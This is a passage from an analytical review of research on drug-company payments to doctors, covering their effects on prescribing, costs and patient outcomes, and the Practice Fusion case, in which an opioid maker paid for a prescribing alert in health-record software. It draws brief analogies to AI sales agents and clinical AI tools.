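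These changes are small for any one doctor. The data covered only a fifth of Part D patients, so an extra 0.029 patients per doctor in the data is about 0.15 across the whole programme. That is roughly one more Medicare patient on the drug at any time for every seven doctors who start receiving payments.

Such small changes can still be very profitable. Carey and colleagues put the cost of a sales visit, including the meal, at about $213. Doctors who received a first payment received an average of 2.8 payments over the following year, costing the company $596 per doctor. The researchers estimated that this brought in about $3,050 of extra sales, after adding patients outside the data and subtracting the rebates that companies give insurers. That is a return of roughly 400%, though they describe the calculation as speculative. The estimate may explain why companies keep paying for visits that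 change little in any one clinic. If an AI sales agent could hold the same conversation for a few cents, its company could profit from a much weaker effect, provided its product sold for a price comparable to a branded drug's.

The estimates combine the effects of the first payment, any later payments, and whatever else the representative did on those visits, such as making a pitch or leaving samples, so they don't isolate the effect of the meal. Open Payments doesn't record visits without a payment. If representatives also called on some of the "unpaid" doctors, the comparison would tend to understate the effect of visits.

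### Small payments and caps on their value

The average meal in the Carey study was worth $16, and about 80% of all payments were under $20. Policymakers have mostly worried about larger payments. Minnesota and Massachusetts banned payments above a certain value, and the American Medical Association strongly discourages them.

Carey and colleagues repeated their analysis using only payments of $20 or less. Monthly spending on the drug rose by $11 in the first six months and by $22 in the rest of the year, compared with $12 and $23 for payments of all sizes. A cap on payments that allows an inexpensive lunch, as PhRMA's code does, would therefore leave most of the measured effect in place.

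Other researchers have also found that the value of a payment matters little. In *The Cost of Influence*, Newham and Valente (2022) studied payments for diabetes drugs in three New England states. The median paid doctor received three payments a year worth $30 in total. Doctors who received more in total did not respond more strongly. Grennan and colleagues found no meaningful difference between the effects of cheap and expensive meals. These findings mostly concern meals and provide little evidence about the few doctors who earn thousands of dollars for speaking or consulting.

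Small payments to doctors can still raise drug costs noticeably. Over four years, companies gave the doctors Newham and Valente studied in Maine and New Hampshire a total of about $27,000 in connection with diabetes drugs. The researchers estimate that a complete ban on gifts would have cut drug costs there by about $820,000, or 3.5% to 4%. That is about $30 for each dollar the companies gave.

The payment data are consistent with two explanations for the weak link between a meal's value and doctors' prescribing. Even a small gift may make doctors feel obliged, or the meal may mainly get the representative a conversation with the doctor, which then influences prescribing. If the second explanation is right, banning meals would reduce prescribing only if it also reduced visits, and an AI agent with access to the buyer would need no gift.

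### Two tests for harm

Carey and colleagues also looked for harm to patients in two ways and found none in either.

They first examined what happened when generic copies of a drug became available. Generics have the same active ingredient and usually cost patients less, so a doctor who kept patients on the brand would be serving the company at their expense. Five heavily used drugs, Abilify, Namenda, Celebrex, Evista and Zyvox, lost patent protection during the study. For each drug, the researchers calculated the share of days of medicine supplied that was generic. Abilify's generic share rose from zero to about 70% in six months. Doctors who had received payments for the brands switched to generics at least as fast as doctors who had not. They appeared to switch faster for four of the five drugs, though most of the differences could have been due to chance.

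Doctors had little opportunity to fail this test. State laws allow, and sometimes require, pharmacists to substitute a generic unless the doctor or patient objects. Companies had also cut their payments by the time generics arrived, and payments for Celebrex, Evista and Zyvox dropped to zero around then. Since the influence of payments fades within a year, the test mostly shows that doctors did not stay loyal to brands that companies had stopped promoting.

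The test also doesn't cover a more common way of overspending, starting a patient on a new brand when an older, cheaper drug with a different ingredient would do. In an earlier study cited by Carey and colleagues, Engelberg, Parsons and Tefft found evidence of harm even on the narrower question. They used doctors' distance from company headquarters to predict who would receive payments, and concluded that payments moved doctors from generics to branded versions of the same drug.

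In their second test, Carey and colleagues asked whether payments led doctors to choose less effective drugs. They took three classes of medicine and gave each drug one score from published trials:

- for statins, the percentage reduction in "bad" cholesterol,
- for a class of blood pressure drugs called angiotensin II receptor blockers, the reduction in blood pressure, and
- for newer antipsychotics, the improvement on a scale of schizophrenia symptoms.

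They then averaged the scores of everything a doctor prescribed in a drug class each month, and tracked that average before and after the doctor's first payment. It barely changed, and the researchers could rule out an average fall of more than 0.007 standard deviations, a tiny change. They also found no meaningful improvement, which counts against the claim that representatives steer doctors towards better medicines.

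The scores are crude because they come from separate trials of different lengths and don't account for side effects. Cholesterol and blood pressure are also surrogate endpoints, which stand in for outcomes such as heart attacks. And because each drug has the same score for every patient, the test cannot detect when doctors prescribe a drug to a patient it doesn't suit.

The scores' biggest limitation for studying overuse is that they compare drugs within a class, among patients who already take one of them. They can't show whether a patient should be taking any drug in the class. If a payment led a doctor to give a good statin to someone at very low risk of heart disease, the doctor's average score would stay the same or even rise, so the scores wouldn't reveal the kind of prescribing that the inverse benefit law predicts. Similarly, an auditor of AI sales who checked only the average accuracy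 of the diagnostic programs that hospitals bought would miss a hospital that used an accurate program on patients for whom nobody had tested it.

Carey and colleagues conclude that neither critics, who call the payments bribes, nor the industry, which calls them education, are wholly accurate, and that some patients may have gained or lost in ways the researchers could not measure. Their results make it unlikely that payments caused a broad shift to weaker drugs within these classes, but do not show whether the added patients needed treatment.

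### Why the estimates range from 2% to 73%

Estimates for particular drug classes vary widely. *Nothing for Something* found an increase in prescribing of about 4% for cancer drugs, and *Drug Diffusion Through Peer Networks* (Agha and Zeltzer, 2019) found an increase of about 5% for blood thinners. An early draft of the statin study put the increase at 73%. Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, publicised that figure in a post titled *Why Your Doctor Shouldn’t Accept That Sandwich*. The version published in a journal in 2025 lowers it to 34% for the average cardiologist.

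| Researchers or study | Drugs | What the estimate covers | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carey and colleagues | 574 Part D drugs | First payment and any that follow, over a year | 1.8% in patients, 7.6% in spending |
| *Nothing for Something* | Cancer drugs | Twelve months after a payment | 4% |
| Newham and Valente | Branded diabetes drugs | The average payment | 4.8% |
| Agha and Zeltzer | New blood thinners | A meal or similar small payment | 5% |
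| Grennan and colleagues | Two branded statins | Having any meal relationship with the maker | 34% |

Much of the gap arises because the studies measure different things. An event study measures the change in prescribing after a payment. If a representative has been bringing a doctor lunch for ten years, the influence of those years is already part of the doctor's usual prescribing, so the event study leaves it out. Grennan and colleagues wanted to know what would happen if companies could provide no meals at all, so they tried to estimate the effect of the whole relationship. They cite this difference to explain why the statin estimate is so much larger, as do Agha and Zeltzer.

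Estimating the whole relationship requires stronger assumptions, because researchers must compare different doctors. Grennan and colleagues used the fact that some teaching hospitals restricted contact with companies. These restrictions gave representatives less reason to work in the surrounding area, so independent cardiologists nearby also received fewer meals. The comparison is fair only if cardiologists near strict hospitals would otherwise prescribe much like those near lenient ones. The researchers checked this assumption against many characteristics of doctors and markets, and they stress that the results depend on comparing similar markets. Their estimate fell by more than half between drafts covering the same drugs and years, which is a reason to treat 34% as less certain than the smaller figures.

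The blood thinner estimate also shrank. Carey and colleagues quote the 2019 draft as finding increases of 10% for small payments and 65% for large ones, but the December 2020 revision gives 5% for meals and similar payments. So the newer estimates for small payments are closer together than the range of 2% to 73% suggests.

Some of the remaining variation in estimates comes from which outcome is reported. Agha and Zeltzer cite the Carey study as finding a 4% increase per payment, Newham and Valente cite it as finding 1.6%, and Carey and colleagues emphasise the 7.6% rise in spending. Studies may therefore seem to disagree only because one reports spending and another counts prescriptions.

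Payments also affect some doctors more than others. Newham and Valente used a machine-learning method that matches each paid doctor with similar unpaid ones, and found individual effects of between 2% and 11%. The largest were among doctors with many patients on a low-income subsidy, which covers most or all of what a patient would otherwise pay for a drug. Doctors seem to have responded less to payments when their patients would bear the cost of the drug than when the public would. For statins, Grennan and colleagues found large effects in some cardiologists and no detectable effect in others. Companies had concentrated on the more responsive cardiologists, so the average effect on doctors whom companies choose to pay is likely to be larger than the effect of buying lunch for a randomly chosen doctor.

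The effects of payments from rival companies can partly cancel out. When Grennan and colleagues accounted for cardiologists who took meals from both statin makers, their estimate of the overall increase in the use of the two brands fell from 34% to 19%. But in 81% of cases where a company paid a doctor for a drug, no maker of a competing drug in the class also paid that doctor. *How often do oncologists receive industry payments from competing companies?* reports that even cancer doctors who take money from every competitor may still prescribe differently from those who take none.

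### Newer evidence on who responds

Most recent work has refined these estimates without overturning them. In *Mapping the Influence of Commercial Detailing on Prescribing Decisions*, a 2026 review of 23 sources, Bhadraj and Mangalasserri conclude that sales visits make doctors more likely to start prescribing a brand, but they did not try to estimate the size of the effect or establish cause.

*The role of physician altruism in the physician-industry relationship*, by Huang, Li and Basu, challenges the average figures more directly. The researchers had 267 US primary care doctors and cardiologists play a game with real money, in which each made 25 decisions about dividing a sum with an anonymous stranger. They classed 48 of the doctors as altruistic for clearly putting the stranger's gain above their own. They matched all the doctors to Open Payments and Part D records for 2014 to 2019.

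The other 219 doctors received about $1,775 a year more from companies than the altruistic ones, after adjustment for age, specialty and type of practice. A year after a first payment for a drug, the less altruistic doctors were writing about 2.5 more prescriptions for it per year, while the altruistic doctors were writing about 2.8 fewer.

The fall in prescribing among altruistic doctors is the weaker result, because it comes from a small group and appears only when the researchers compare doctors who had received a payment with doctors who would receive one later. When they also included doctors who never received one, altruistic doctors' prescribing was already rising before the payment, which suggests that representatives had noticed the rise and targeted them. After the researchers allowed for such trends, the increase among less altruistic doctors remained, but the fall among altruistic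 doctors was no longer distinguishable from zero. This makes the flat trend before payments in the Carey study less reassuring, because an average over hundreds of thousands of doctors can look flat even if prescribing was already rising in some groups.

The difference between altruistic and other doctors was largest for diabetes drugs and blood thinners, many of which have close substitutes. It was small for heart drugs, some of which have clear benefits and few alternatives, and cardiologists prescribed more of these after a payment whether or not they were altruistic. Huang, Li and Basu suggest that representatives may pass on useful information about drugs that stand out, while payments for interchangeable drugs work mainly by appealing to the doctor's self-interest. They could not confirm this because they did not observe what representatives said. If they are right, buyers learn the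 most from promotion when a product is clearly better than the alternatives, and promotion is most persuasive when they have little reason to prefer the product.

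## Cancer drugs, blood thinners and statins: whether the extra prescribing helped patients

More prescribing is good for patients if doctors had been treating too few people, and bad if the added patients gain little or come to harm. The Part D event study couldn't distinguish these cases because it rated the drugs doctors chose, not whether each patient needed one. Researchers came closer in studies of cancer drugs, blood thinners and statins, where they counted deaths, checked prescriptions against guidelines, and estimated the value of wider use.

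### Cancer drugs and survival

Survival is the most important result in trials of cancer drugs, and Medicare records when patients die. For *Nothing for Something*, the economists Colleen Carey, Michael Daly and Jing Li matched Open Payments to Medicare records for 99 cancer drugs that doctors administer, mostly by injection or infusion. The records cover more than 20,000 doctors and a fifth of the patients in traditional Medicare from 2014 to 2018. About 67% of the doctors received at least one payment for a cancer drug. Almost all the payments were meals, and 90% were worth less than $35.

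The researchers used the same before-and-after method as the Part D study and found that monthly spending on the promoted drug rose by about $41 per doctor, or 4%, in the year after a first payment. The rise began in the month of the payment and lasted about ten months. Because the researchers required a year without payments before the first one, the result applies best to doctors who see representatives occasionally.

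After a doctor received a first payment from any company, total spending on all the cancer drugs that doctor prescribed rose by 8.9%, and the number of patients taking them rose by 6.3%. The average price of the drugs did not change noticeably, so most of the extra money went on treating more people.

The researchers used cancer type, other illnesses, hospital stays and demographic details to predict each patient's risk of dying within twelve months. By the third quarter after a payment, the average predicted risk among a doctor's patients was about 5% lower than before. Doctors had extended treatment to healthier patients, as the inverse benefit law predicts.

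Adding healthier patients should have lowered the death rate even if the drugs did nothing for them, but the researchers detected no fall. Their confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with the data, excludes a drop in one-year mortality of more than about 0.74 percentage points. About 170 in every 1,000 patients died within a year, and payments are unlikely to have prevented more than seven deaths per 1,000. A smaller benefit or some harm is still possible. When the researchers adjusted for the patients' lower predicted risk, the largest plausible benefit shrank to 0.2 points, and the best estimate was a 0.64-point rise in mortality, which could be due to chance.

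### What the death rates rule out

The researchers argue that they would have detected a benefit as large as the one trials report. Immunotherapies, which help the immune system attack a cancer, accounted for about two-thirds of the payments. By one estimate, these drugs halve the 6.2 percentage points that cancer adds to a Medicare patient's chance of dying within a year, a gain of 3.1 points. Two-thirds of that gain is about 2.05 points, far more than 0.74 points.

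This comparison would be fair if all of a paid doctor's patients had moved to better drugs, but only about one in 17 was an addition. If each added patient's risk fell by 3.1 points, the average across all the doctor's patients would fall by less than 0.2 points, too little for the study to detect. The death rate also covers only people on cancer drugs, so it can't show how the added patients would have fared without those drugs. The study is therefore strong evidence against a broad improvement among paid doctors' patients, and weaker evidence that the added patients gained nothing. Carey, quoted by WUSF (2024), makes a suitably narrow claim that payments do not seem to switch patients to drugs that keep them alive longer than the ones they would otherwise have had.

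The researchers also asked whether the extra treatment could be worth its cost. They measured benefit in quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year:

cost per year gained = extra spending ÷ (deaths prevented per patient × years gained per death prevented × patients)

Extra spending came to $10,995 a year for each paid doctor in the sample, spread over 8.56 patients, and each death prevented counted as 4.63 quality-adjusted life years. The data are consistent with payments preventing at most 7.41 deaths per 1,000 patients. At that rate, each quality-adjusted year cost about $37,000, which is good value by American standards. Adjusting for the patients' lower risk reduces the maximum to 1.98 deaths per 1,000 and raises the cost to about $140,000, above the usual US threshold of $100,000. Both figures assume the best plausible result for the drugs,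 so the true cost is probably higher.

Longer follow-up might change the result for the healthier patients. Someone with a slow-growing cancer is unlikely to die within a year with or without the drug, so any benefit would appear later. The researchers also tracked deaths over 24 months and found, if anything, slightly more after a payment, but their records ended in 2018. Five or ten years of data could show that the drugs eventually improved survival, or that they added little for cancers that surgery or radiation usually controls. Counting deaths would still miss side effects and quality of life.

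The *Journal of Public Economics* published *Nothing for Something* in 2025. *Jing Li Reveals Impact of Pharma Marketing on Medicare Expenditure and Prescribing*, the University of Washington School of Pharmacy's summary of the published article, reports the main findings unchanged.

### Treatments that guidelines advise against

Another way to detect overuse is to look for treatments that doctors already have good reason to avoid. In *Pharmaceutical industry payments and delivery of non-recommended and low value cancer drugs*, Mitchell, Dusetzina and colleagues (2023) examined four such treatments among Medicare patients diagnosed with cancer between 2014 and 2019.

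Guidelines discouraged using denosumab, which protects bones, for prostate cancer that still responds to hormone treatment. They also discouraged giving growth factors, which raise the white blood cell count, to patients whose chemotherapy carries little risk of the fevers these drugs prevent. The other two treatments cost more without working better. They were nab-paclitaxel, used in place of ordinary paclitaxel for breast or lung cancer, and branded drugs that had a cheaper equivalent.

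The researchers compared patients whose oncologist had received a payment related to the drug in the year before diagnosis with patients whose oncologist had not.

| Treatment | Patients | Use when the oncologist had a recent payment | Use when the oncologist had none | Difference within the same oncologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denosumab | 9,799 | 49.5% | 31.4% | 7.4 points |
| Growth factors | 271,485 | 32.1% | 26.6% | 0.4 points (could be chance) |
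| Nab-paclitaxel | 86,394 | 15.1% | 7.3% | 1.7 points |
| Branded drugs | 13,386 | 83.5% | 88.3% | 1.2 points (could be chance) |

The last column compares an oncologist's patients after a recent payment with the same oncologist's patients at other times. This removes lasting differences between doctors, such as specialty or hospital, and makes the gaps much smaller. Much of the raw difference therefore probably reflects which doctors accept payments. But Mitchell and colleagues point out that the within-doctor figures may be too low because they leave out the lasting influence of older payments. The Part D event study has the same limitation.

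Denosumab is the most worrying case. Two large trials found that a similar drug did not reduce fractures and other bone complications at this stage of prostate cancer, and nobody had tested denosumab itself for this purpose. Denosumab can cause fatally low calcium and destroy bone in the jaw. Among oncologists who received payments, the median total was $63 over the year. The 7.4-point estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 2.5 to 12.2 points. The median oncologist had only one such patient, and a doctor with one patient adds nothing to a within-doctor comparison.

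The researchers suggest that how clear the advice was may explain why payments made a difference for some drugs and not others. The American Society of Clinical Oncology had listed the growth factors in a prominent statement on treatments to question, while a leading guideline on denosumab was harder to interpret. A company's message may have less influence on a doctor who has already heard clear advice against the treatment. Four drugs are too few to test this idea.

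The researchers chose treatments known to be poor, so they could find overuse but not better care for undertreated patients. They also didn't measure patients' outcomes. But if doctors had learned from representatives which patients to treat, they should have used these four treatments less after a payment, and the within-doctor comparison showed no clear drop in any of them.

### Blood thinners, and how payments reach a doctor's colleagues

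Agha and Zeltzer looked at both suitable and unsuitable patients for three blood thinners, Eliquis, Pradaxa and Xarelto, which came on the market between 2010 and 2012. Doctors prescribe them mainly to prevent strokes and other clots, often in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. They cost more than $500 a month, many times the price of the older drug warfarin, but they are more convenient, interact with fewer other medicines and need no laboratory monitoring. If promotion ever works by spreading news of a useful advance, it should do so for drugs like these.

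In the version published in 2022, Agha and Zeltzer estimate that payments raised prescriptions for the marketed drugs by 23% over three years. Some of the extra prescriptions went to patients for whom guidelines recommended a blood thinner, and some to patients with a contraindication. Agha and Zeltzer found no evidence that doctors followed guidelines more closely for patients with atrial fibrillation after a payment. Promotion seems to have reduced underuse in some patients and caused overuse in others, much as requests for Paxil did in the trial with actors posing as patients.

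About a quarter of the increase came from doctors whose peers had received money. Two doctors counted as peers if they had treated at least 11 of the same Medicare patients within a year. Companies paid fewer than 1% of doctors to speak or consult, but these fees, with a median of more than $2,000, made up two-thirds of the money spent. They went disproportionately to specialists with many professional contacts.

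After one of these fees, the doctor who received it prescribed the drug to 0.37 more patients per quarter, and each peer prescribed it to about 0.02 more, an increase of roughly 2%. Paid doctors had more than 60 peers on average, so a paid doctor's peers together added at least 1.2 patients per quarter, about three times as many as the paid doctor did.

Companies had not chosen to pay the peers, so the peers are less likely to have simply been enthusiasts for the drug. But prescribing was already rising before the first payment, among both paid doctors and their peers. Agha and Zeltzer assumed that this rise would have continued in a straight line, and measured the effect as the departure from that line. Uptake of new drugs often accelerates for a while without any payments, so these estimates are less secure than those for cancer drugs, where the earlier trends were flat.

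If AI products spread among colleagues in a similar way, an AI sales agent that persuaded one respected clinician could affect purchases by people it had never spoken to. A study that followed only the people who talked to the agent would miss this effect.

### The case that meals for statins helped patients

Too few people take statins by the standards of US cardiologists' professional body, whose 2013 guidelines would have raised use by 24% if followed in full. Grennan and colleagues therefore asked whether meals from the makers of Lipitor and Crestor had moved doctors' prescribing closer to the right level in 2011 and 2012.

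The researchers compared regions with strict and lenient teaching hospitals using the American Medical Student Association's scores for each hospital's rules on matters such as gifts and sales visits. For each cardiologist, they combined the scores from the wider region, excluding the cardiologist's own hospital and immediate area, and gave more weight to regions where more doctors worked for teaching hospitals. Cardiologists were about seven percentage points less likely to receive a meal where this combined score was one standard deviation higher.

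To see how this yields an estimate of the effect of meals, suppose (with invented numbers) that 60% of cardiologists receive meals in lenient regions and 50% in strict ones, and that prescribing of the promoted drug is 3% lower in the strict regions. If meals are the only reason for the prescribing gap, removing them from a tenth of the doctors lowered average prescribing by 3%, so receiving meals raises a doctor's prescribing by about 3 ÷ 0.10, or 30%. Dividing by 0.10 also magnifies errors. If one percentage point of the prescribing gap had another cause, such as a more cautious local medical culture, the estimate would be ten points too high.

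A simulated ban on meals reduced total statin use by about 5%. Of every 12 branded prescriptions that the meals added, roughly seven went to patients who would otherwise have had no statin, and five replaced a generic. Patients paid about seven times as much for the brands as for generics.

High prices partly caused the underuse. In the researchers' model, statins had 15.7% of the heart-drug market with meals and would have had 15.0% without them. If patients had paid only what the drugs cost to make, the share without meals would have been 16.3%. Meals therefore offset about half of the loss in use caused by high prices, but they did so by increasing sales of the expensive drugs.

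A simple sum shows when that trade is worthwhile. Let V be the value of a month's treatment to a newly treated patient, B the price of the brand and G the price of the generic. Patients and insurers together gain from the 12 added prescriptions if

7(V − B) > 5(B − G)

The left side is the benefit from treating seven more people, and the right side is the money wasted on five who could have taken a generic. This calculation assumes the brand and the generic are equally good and leaves out any effect of meals on prices, which the full model includes.

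The result depends mostly on V. Economists often infer a product's value from what people buy, but this fails if doctors and patients undervalue statins. Grennan and colleagues therefore allowed choices to understate the true value by an amount they call the decision error. If that error is zero, meals harm patients and insurers. Meals help them only if choices undervalue a month of statins by more than $225.

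The researchers based their estimate of the error on a British trial, which suggests that taking a statin consistently for five years adds about 0.69 years of life. After allowing for patients who skip pills, they valued a month's treatment at $516 and estimated the decision error at $368. Because $368 is well above $225, they conclude in the latest version, published in 2025, that meals benefited consumers. The estimated gain is slightly more than half of what consumers gained when generic Lipitor arrived.

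An earlier draft, *Physician-Industry Interactions* (Grennan, Myers and colleagues, 2018), gave more weight to the possibility that consumers lost. It estimated that meals cost consumers $190 million if the meals only persuaded doctors. If the added patients were suitable for statins, the added treatment would be worth about $1.2 billion, but the draft called their suitability a strong assumption and offered the figure only as a caveat. The later version includes the medical evidence in its main conclusion. The prescribing data alone can't establish that consumers gained.

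The British trial's results may not apply to the added patients. The people in the trial had heart disease, other blocked arteries or diabetes, and those who start a statin because of a company lunch may be healthier. Grennan and colleagues calculate that consumers still gain if at least 61% of patients benefit as much as those in the trial, even if the rest gain nothing. That margin is reassuring only if companies influence prescribing for suitable and unsuitable patients alike, but in the cancer study the added patients were healthier than the rest.

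The benefit probably did not come from new information either. By 2011 Lipitor had been on sale for 15 years and Crestor for eight, so cardiologists had little left to learn about them, according to the 2018 draft. Meals may instead have reduced underuse by reminding doctors of the drugs or simply persuading them to prescribe more.

### When promotion corrects underuse and when it causes overuse

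These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the effect of promotion depends on which patients receive the extra prescriptions. If a drug works well and many suitable people go without it, the next patient to get it is likely to benefit. As use spreads, the remaining patients have less to gain, and the same sales pitch begins to cause overuse.

In 2011, the next patient prescribed a statin would probably still have benefited. The same was not true of denosumab for prostate cancer that still responds to hormone treatment, since no trial had shown that it helped. Suitable patients were going without blood thinners while some unsuitable ones were taking them, so more prescribing could help some patients but not others. To do only good, promotion would have had to distinguish between the two groups, and it evidently did not.

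Whether sales visits help patients also depends on which doctors the company visits. The statin makers favoured cardiologists who would otherwise have prescribed less of their drugs than average, so their visits were more likely to correct underuse. In Marquardt and Ryan's data on other drugs, companies often sought out doctors who already prescribed too much.

Promotion can be an expensive way to correct underuse. A campaign for generic statins could have reached the same untreated patients without moving others to expensive brands. But the makers of generics did not buy meals for doctors, because competition had left them with thin profit margins. Grennan and colleagues suggest that regulators could allow meals only for drugs that doctors underuse according to the clinical evidence, though they concede that this would be much harder to administer than a general ban. A general ban would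 give up benefits like those they estimate for statins, but it would also prevent harm like that caused by the marketing of the opioid OxyContin, whose effects they call devastating.

Similarly, even a purely persuasive sales pitch for AI could help a hospital that ignores a reliable diagnostic program, but it could also lead staff to use the program on patients or tasks for which it is less reliable. To tell which has happened, the hospital would need test results for the additional uses. For statins, researchers could at least use a large trial to estimate the benefit of further treatment.

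## Drug promotion inside clinical software: Practice Fusion and OpenEvidence

Unlike sales visits and meals, which reach doctors between patients, clinical decision support software gives clinicians alerts or advice while they treat a patient. These alerts often improve care. *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision* (Li and Zhou, 2025) cites research in which alerts reduced harm from medicines and steered doctors away from unnecessary, expensive orders. But a drug company that can shape an alert can also influence a doctor at the moment of prescribing. The software firm Practice Fusion sold that opportunity to the maker of the opioid OxyContin.

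### How the pain alert worked

Practice Fusion, founded in 2005, made electronic health record software, which doctors use to keep notes and write prescriptions. From 2011 a US government programme paid doctors up to $44,000 each to use certified software of this kind. By 2013 investors valued Practice Fusion at about $700 million.

That autumn the company began asking Purdue Pharma, OxyContin's maker, for money. Li and Zhou describe the deal using the statement of facts from the later criminal case. Purdue was concerned that doctors were "hesitant about using high dosages" of opioids. Practice Fusion proposed an "unbranded" alert about pain that would include opioids among the treatments. The companies signed contracts in March 2016, Purdue agreed to pay about $1 million, and the alert went live that July.

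An alert that recommended opioids for everyone would have aroused suspicion, so Practice Fusion built up to the suggestion in steps:

1. The software prompted the doctor to record a pain score for the patient.
2. It displayed the patient's scores from the previous three months, with a questionnaire on how severe the pain was and how it affected the patient's life.
3. If the patient had scored four or more twice within four months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, a menu of treatments appeared. One of them was "Opioid Therapy".

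The other treatments on the menu came from a *New England Journal of Medicine* article, a respectable source, but the article was not meant as a guide to treating chronic pain. Practice Fusion added the opioid option without regard to the patient's condition. Purdue's extended-release opioids carry a black box warning about addiction and overdose and are labeled only for severe, lasting pain that other treatments cannot control. The menu also offered them for milder and shorter-lived pain, and doctors had no sign that a drug company had paid for the menu.

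The alert appeared during 21 million visits by 7.5 million patients in its first five months. It had appeared more than 230 million times by the spring of 2019, when Practice Fusion suspended it. Purdue's payment came to less than half a cent per alert, compared with about $213 for a sales visit with a meal. Practice Fusion predicted that the alert would bring in $8.5 million to $11.3 million in opioid revenue.

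### What Practice Fusion admitted and what remained an allegation

In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million to end criminal and civil investigations. The US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* calls the case the first criminal action against a maker of health-record software. It refers to Purdue only as "a major opioid company".

Practice Fusion admitted to soliciting and receiving kickbacks from an opioid company in return for using its software to influence opioid prescribing. The opioid company's marketing department provided the money and helped design an alert in the software. Both companies went ahead because they believed the alert would change what doctors prescribed, and Practice Fusion told the opioid company that it would bring a good return on investment.

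Prosecutors charged Practice Fusion with two felonies but agreed to defer prosecution on conditions. The company paid a criminal fine of about $25.4 million and forfeited the kickback of nearly $1 million. It also had to publish documents about its conduct on a website and report any similar kickbacks it discovered at other software companies.

The remaining $118.6 million or so went to settle civil claims. Apart from the conduct that Practice Fusion admitted in the criminal case, the claims were allegations, and no court ruled on them.

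The Department of Justice also alleged that drug companies paid Practice Fusion for thirteen other sponsored alerts intended to increase sales of their products. It alleged that Practice Fusion let the sponsors help design the alerts by choosing the guidelines behind them, setting the criteria for when they appeared and, in some cases, writing their text. If that is accurate, a sponsor could have widened the group of patients for whom a drug seemed appropriate without making a false statement about the drug. Brody and Light describe drug companies doing much the same thing by lowering the threshold for a diagnosis.

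The government also alleged that Practice Fusion had misrepresented its software. To be certified, the software had to let users export standardised summaries for all their patients, so that a practice could take its records elsewhere. According to the government, several versions couldn't do this, and Practice Fusion concealed the fact from the certifying body, then disabled the feature altogether after it obtained the certificate, so doctors had to ask the company for their patients' data. The software also allegedly lacked standard medical vocabularies that the rules required. Doctors who trusted the certificate then unknowingly made false statements when they claimed government payments for using certified software.

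This is the claim in the case most like a company overselling an AI system, because Practice Fusion allegedly misdescribed the software itself. The certificate was meant to spare doctors from testing the software, but it failed because the certifier relied on what the seller said. However, the missing features concerned data handling, and the allegation is not evidence about whether the software's medical advice was reliable.

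### The effect on opioid prescribing

Li and Zhou, economists at Columbia University and Boston University, measured how prescribing changed. From government records, they identified 5,401 doctors who had adopted Practice Fusion's software between 2011 and 2015, before the alert existed. They compared them with doctors in the same areas and specialties who used different software, for a total of about 57,000 doctors. Their data covered each doctor's Medicare Part D prescriptions from 2013 to 2021, with a separate count for long-acting opioids, the category that includes Purdue's products.

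This design avoids the selection problem in research on meals, because the Practice Fusion doctors had chosen their software years earlier and could not have known about the alert. They had also prescribed slightly less long-acting opioid medication than their neighbours, so the comparison doesn't start with a group that already favoured the drugs. Doctors almost never changed software, and the chance that one would switch to Practice Fusion in a given year was 0.08%.

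| Average long-acting opioid prescriptions per doctor per year | 2013–2015, before the alert | 2016–2018, alert active from July 2016 | 2019–2021, alert suspended in spring 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice Fusion doctors | 16.2 | 13.7 | 9.5 |
| Comparison doctors | 17.5 | 13.9 | 8.7 |
| Difference | −1.3 | −0.1 | +0.8 |

Both groups were cutting back on prescriptions because regulators had added new warnings and new guidelines had urged caution. The alert appears to have slowed the decline. Before the alert, the Practice Fusion doctors wrote 1.3 fewer prescriptions a year than the comparison group. While it was active, that gap shrank by about 1.1 prescriptions. Afterwards, they wrote 0.8 more than the comparison group, a relative gain of about 2.1 from before the alert.

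Li and Zhou refined this with a difference-in-differences equation much like the one Carey and colleagues used for meals, but they compared doctors within the same area and adjusted for patient characteristics such as age and health. After capping extreme values, they estimated an effect of 0.74 extra prescriptions per doctor per year during the alert and 1.43 afterwards. That is small for any one doctor, but across more than 5,000 doctors it adds up to several thousand extra prescriptions a year for an addictive drug, in Medicare alone.

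Li and Zhou's main estimates are that prescriptions rose 5.9% during the alert and 11.6% afterwards, relative to the comparison doctors. They calculated these using logarithms, which can mislead when many values are zero, and more than half of the yearly records in their data showed no long-acting opioids. A method better suited to counts gave about 5% and 11%, which supports the prescription estimates. But for days of medicine supplied, the logarithmic estimates of 11.4% and 23.1% are unreliable, because they are roughly twice those from the count method. Li and Zhou warn against reading the logarithmic figures for days supplied as percentages. The same caution applies to their cost estimates of 15.4% and 30.8%, which come from the same kind of calculation, and to the roughly $2 million a year in extra Medicare spending that they derive from the 15.4% estimate.

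Several checks support the view that the alert caused the change. The Practice Fusion doctors did not prescribe noticeably more short-acting opioids, antibiotics or antipsychotics, none of which the alert promoted. The gap in long-acting opioid prescribing widened each year while the alert was active and stopped widening after Practice Fusion suspended it. Earlier research gave some reason to expect a different result, because doctors often distrust or discount advice from algorithms.

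The main doubt is whether the two groups would have followed the same trend without the alert. Prescribing was falling fast everywhere, and the Practice Fusion doctors started lower, so they had less to cut. That cannot fully explain the result, because they ended up above the comparison group and also cut back by a smaller proportion, 41% against 50%. But Li and Zhou had only three years of data from before the alert to check that the two groups were moving in parallel. They calculated how far the groups could have drifted apart for other reasons before the result became statistically doubtful. The result holds if the yearly drift after 2016 was up to three-quarters of the largest drift seen before, and is borderline if the two were equal. This is reasonable support, though weaker than the long, flat trends before payments in the research on meals. Li and Zhou also could not see which doctors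 had acted on the alert, only which ones had used the software.

### Prescribing after the alert had gone

The effect of meals on patient numbers faded within a year, but the alert's effect was still visible two years after the alert was removed. Li and Zhou conclude that repeated exposure changed doctors' habits, and that switching off a biased tool therefore does not undo its influence.

A simpler explanation is that patients who started on opioids during those years kept asking for them. Li and Zhou tested this in two ways. First, they counted the patients receiving long-acting opioids from each Practice Fusion doctor. The number was about 2.8% higher than expected during the alert and 4.3% higher afterwards, while the amount per patient did not clearly change. So the doctors prescribed the drugs to more patients, but some of those in the later count could have started earlier.

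In the second, better test, Li and Zhou looked at doctors who moved to another city after 2019 and so saw mostly new patients. The estimated effect among them was about as large as in the full group, but only borderline statistically significant. It was larger and clearer among doctors who moved to another state, where they need a new licence and can seldom keep treating their old patients, but this group was small. Dependent patients therefore don't seem to account for all of the persistence.

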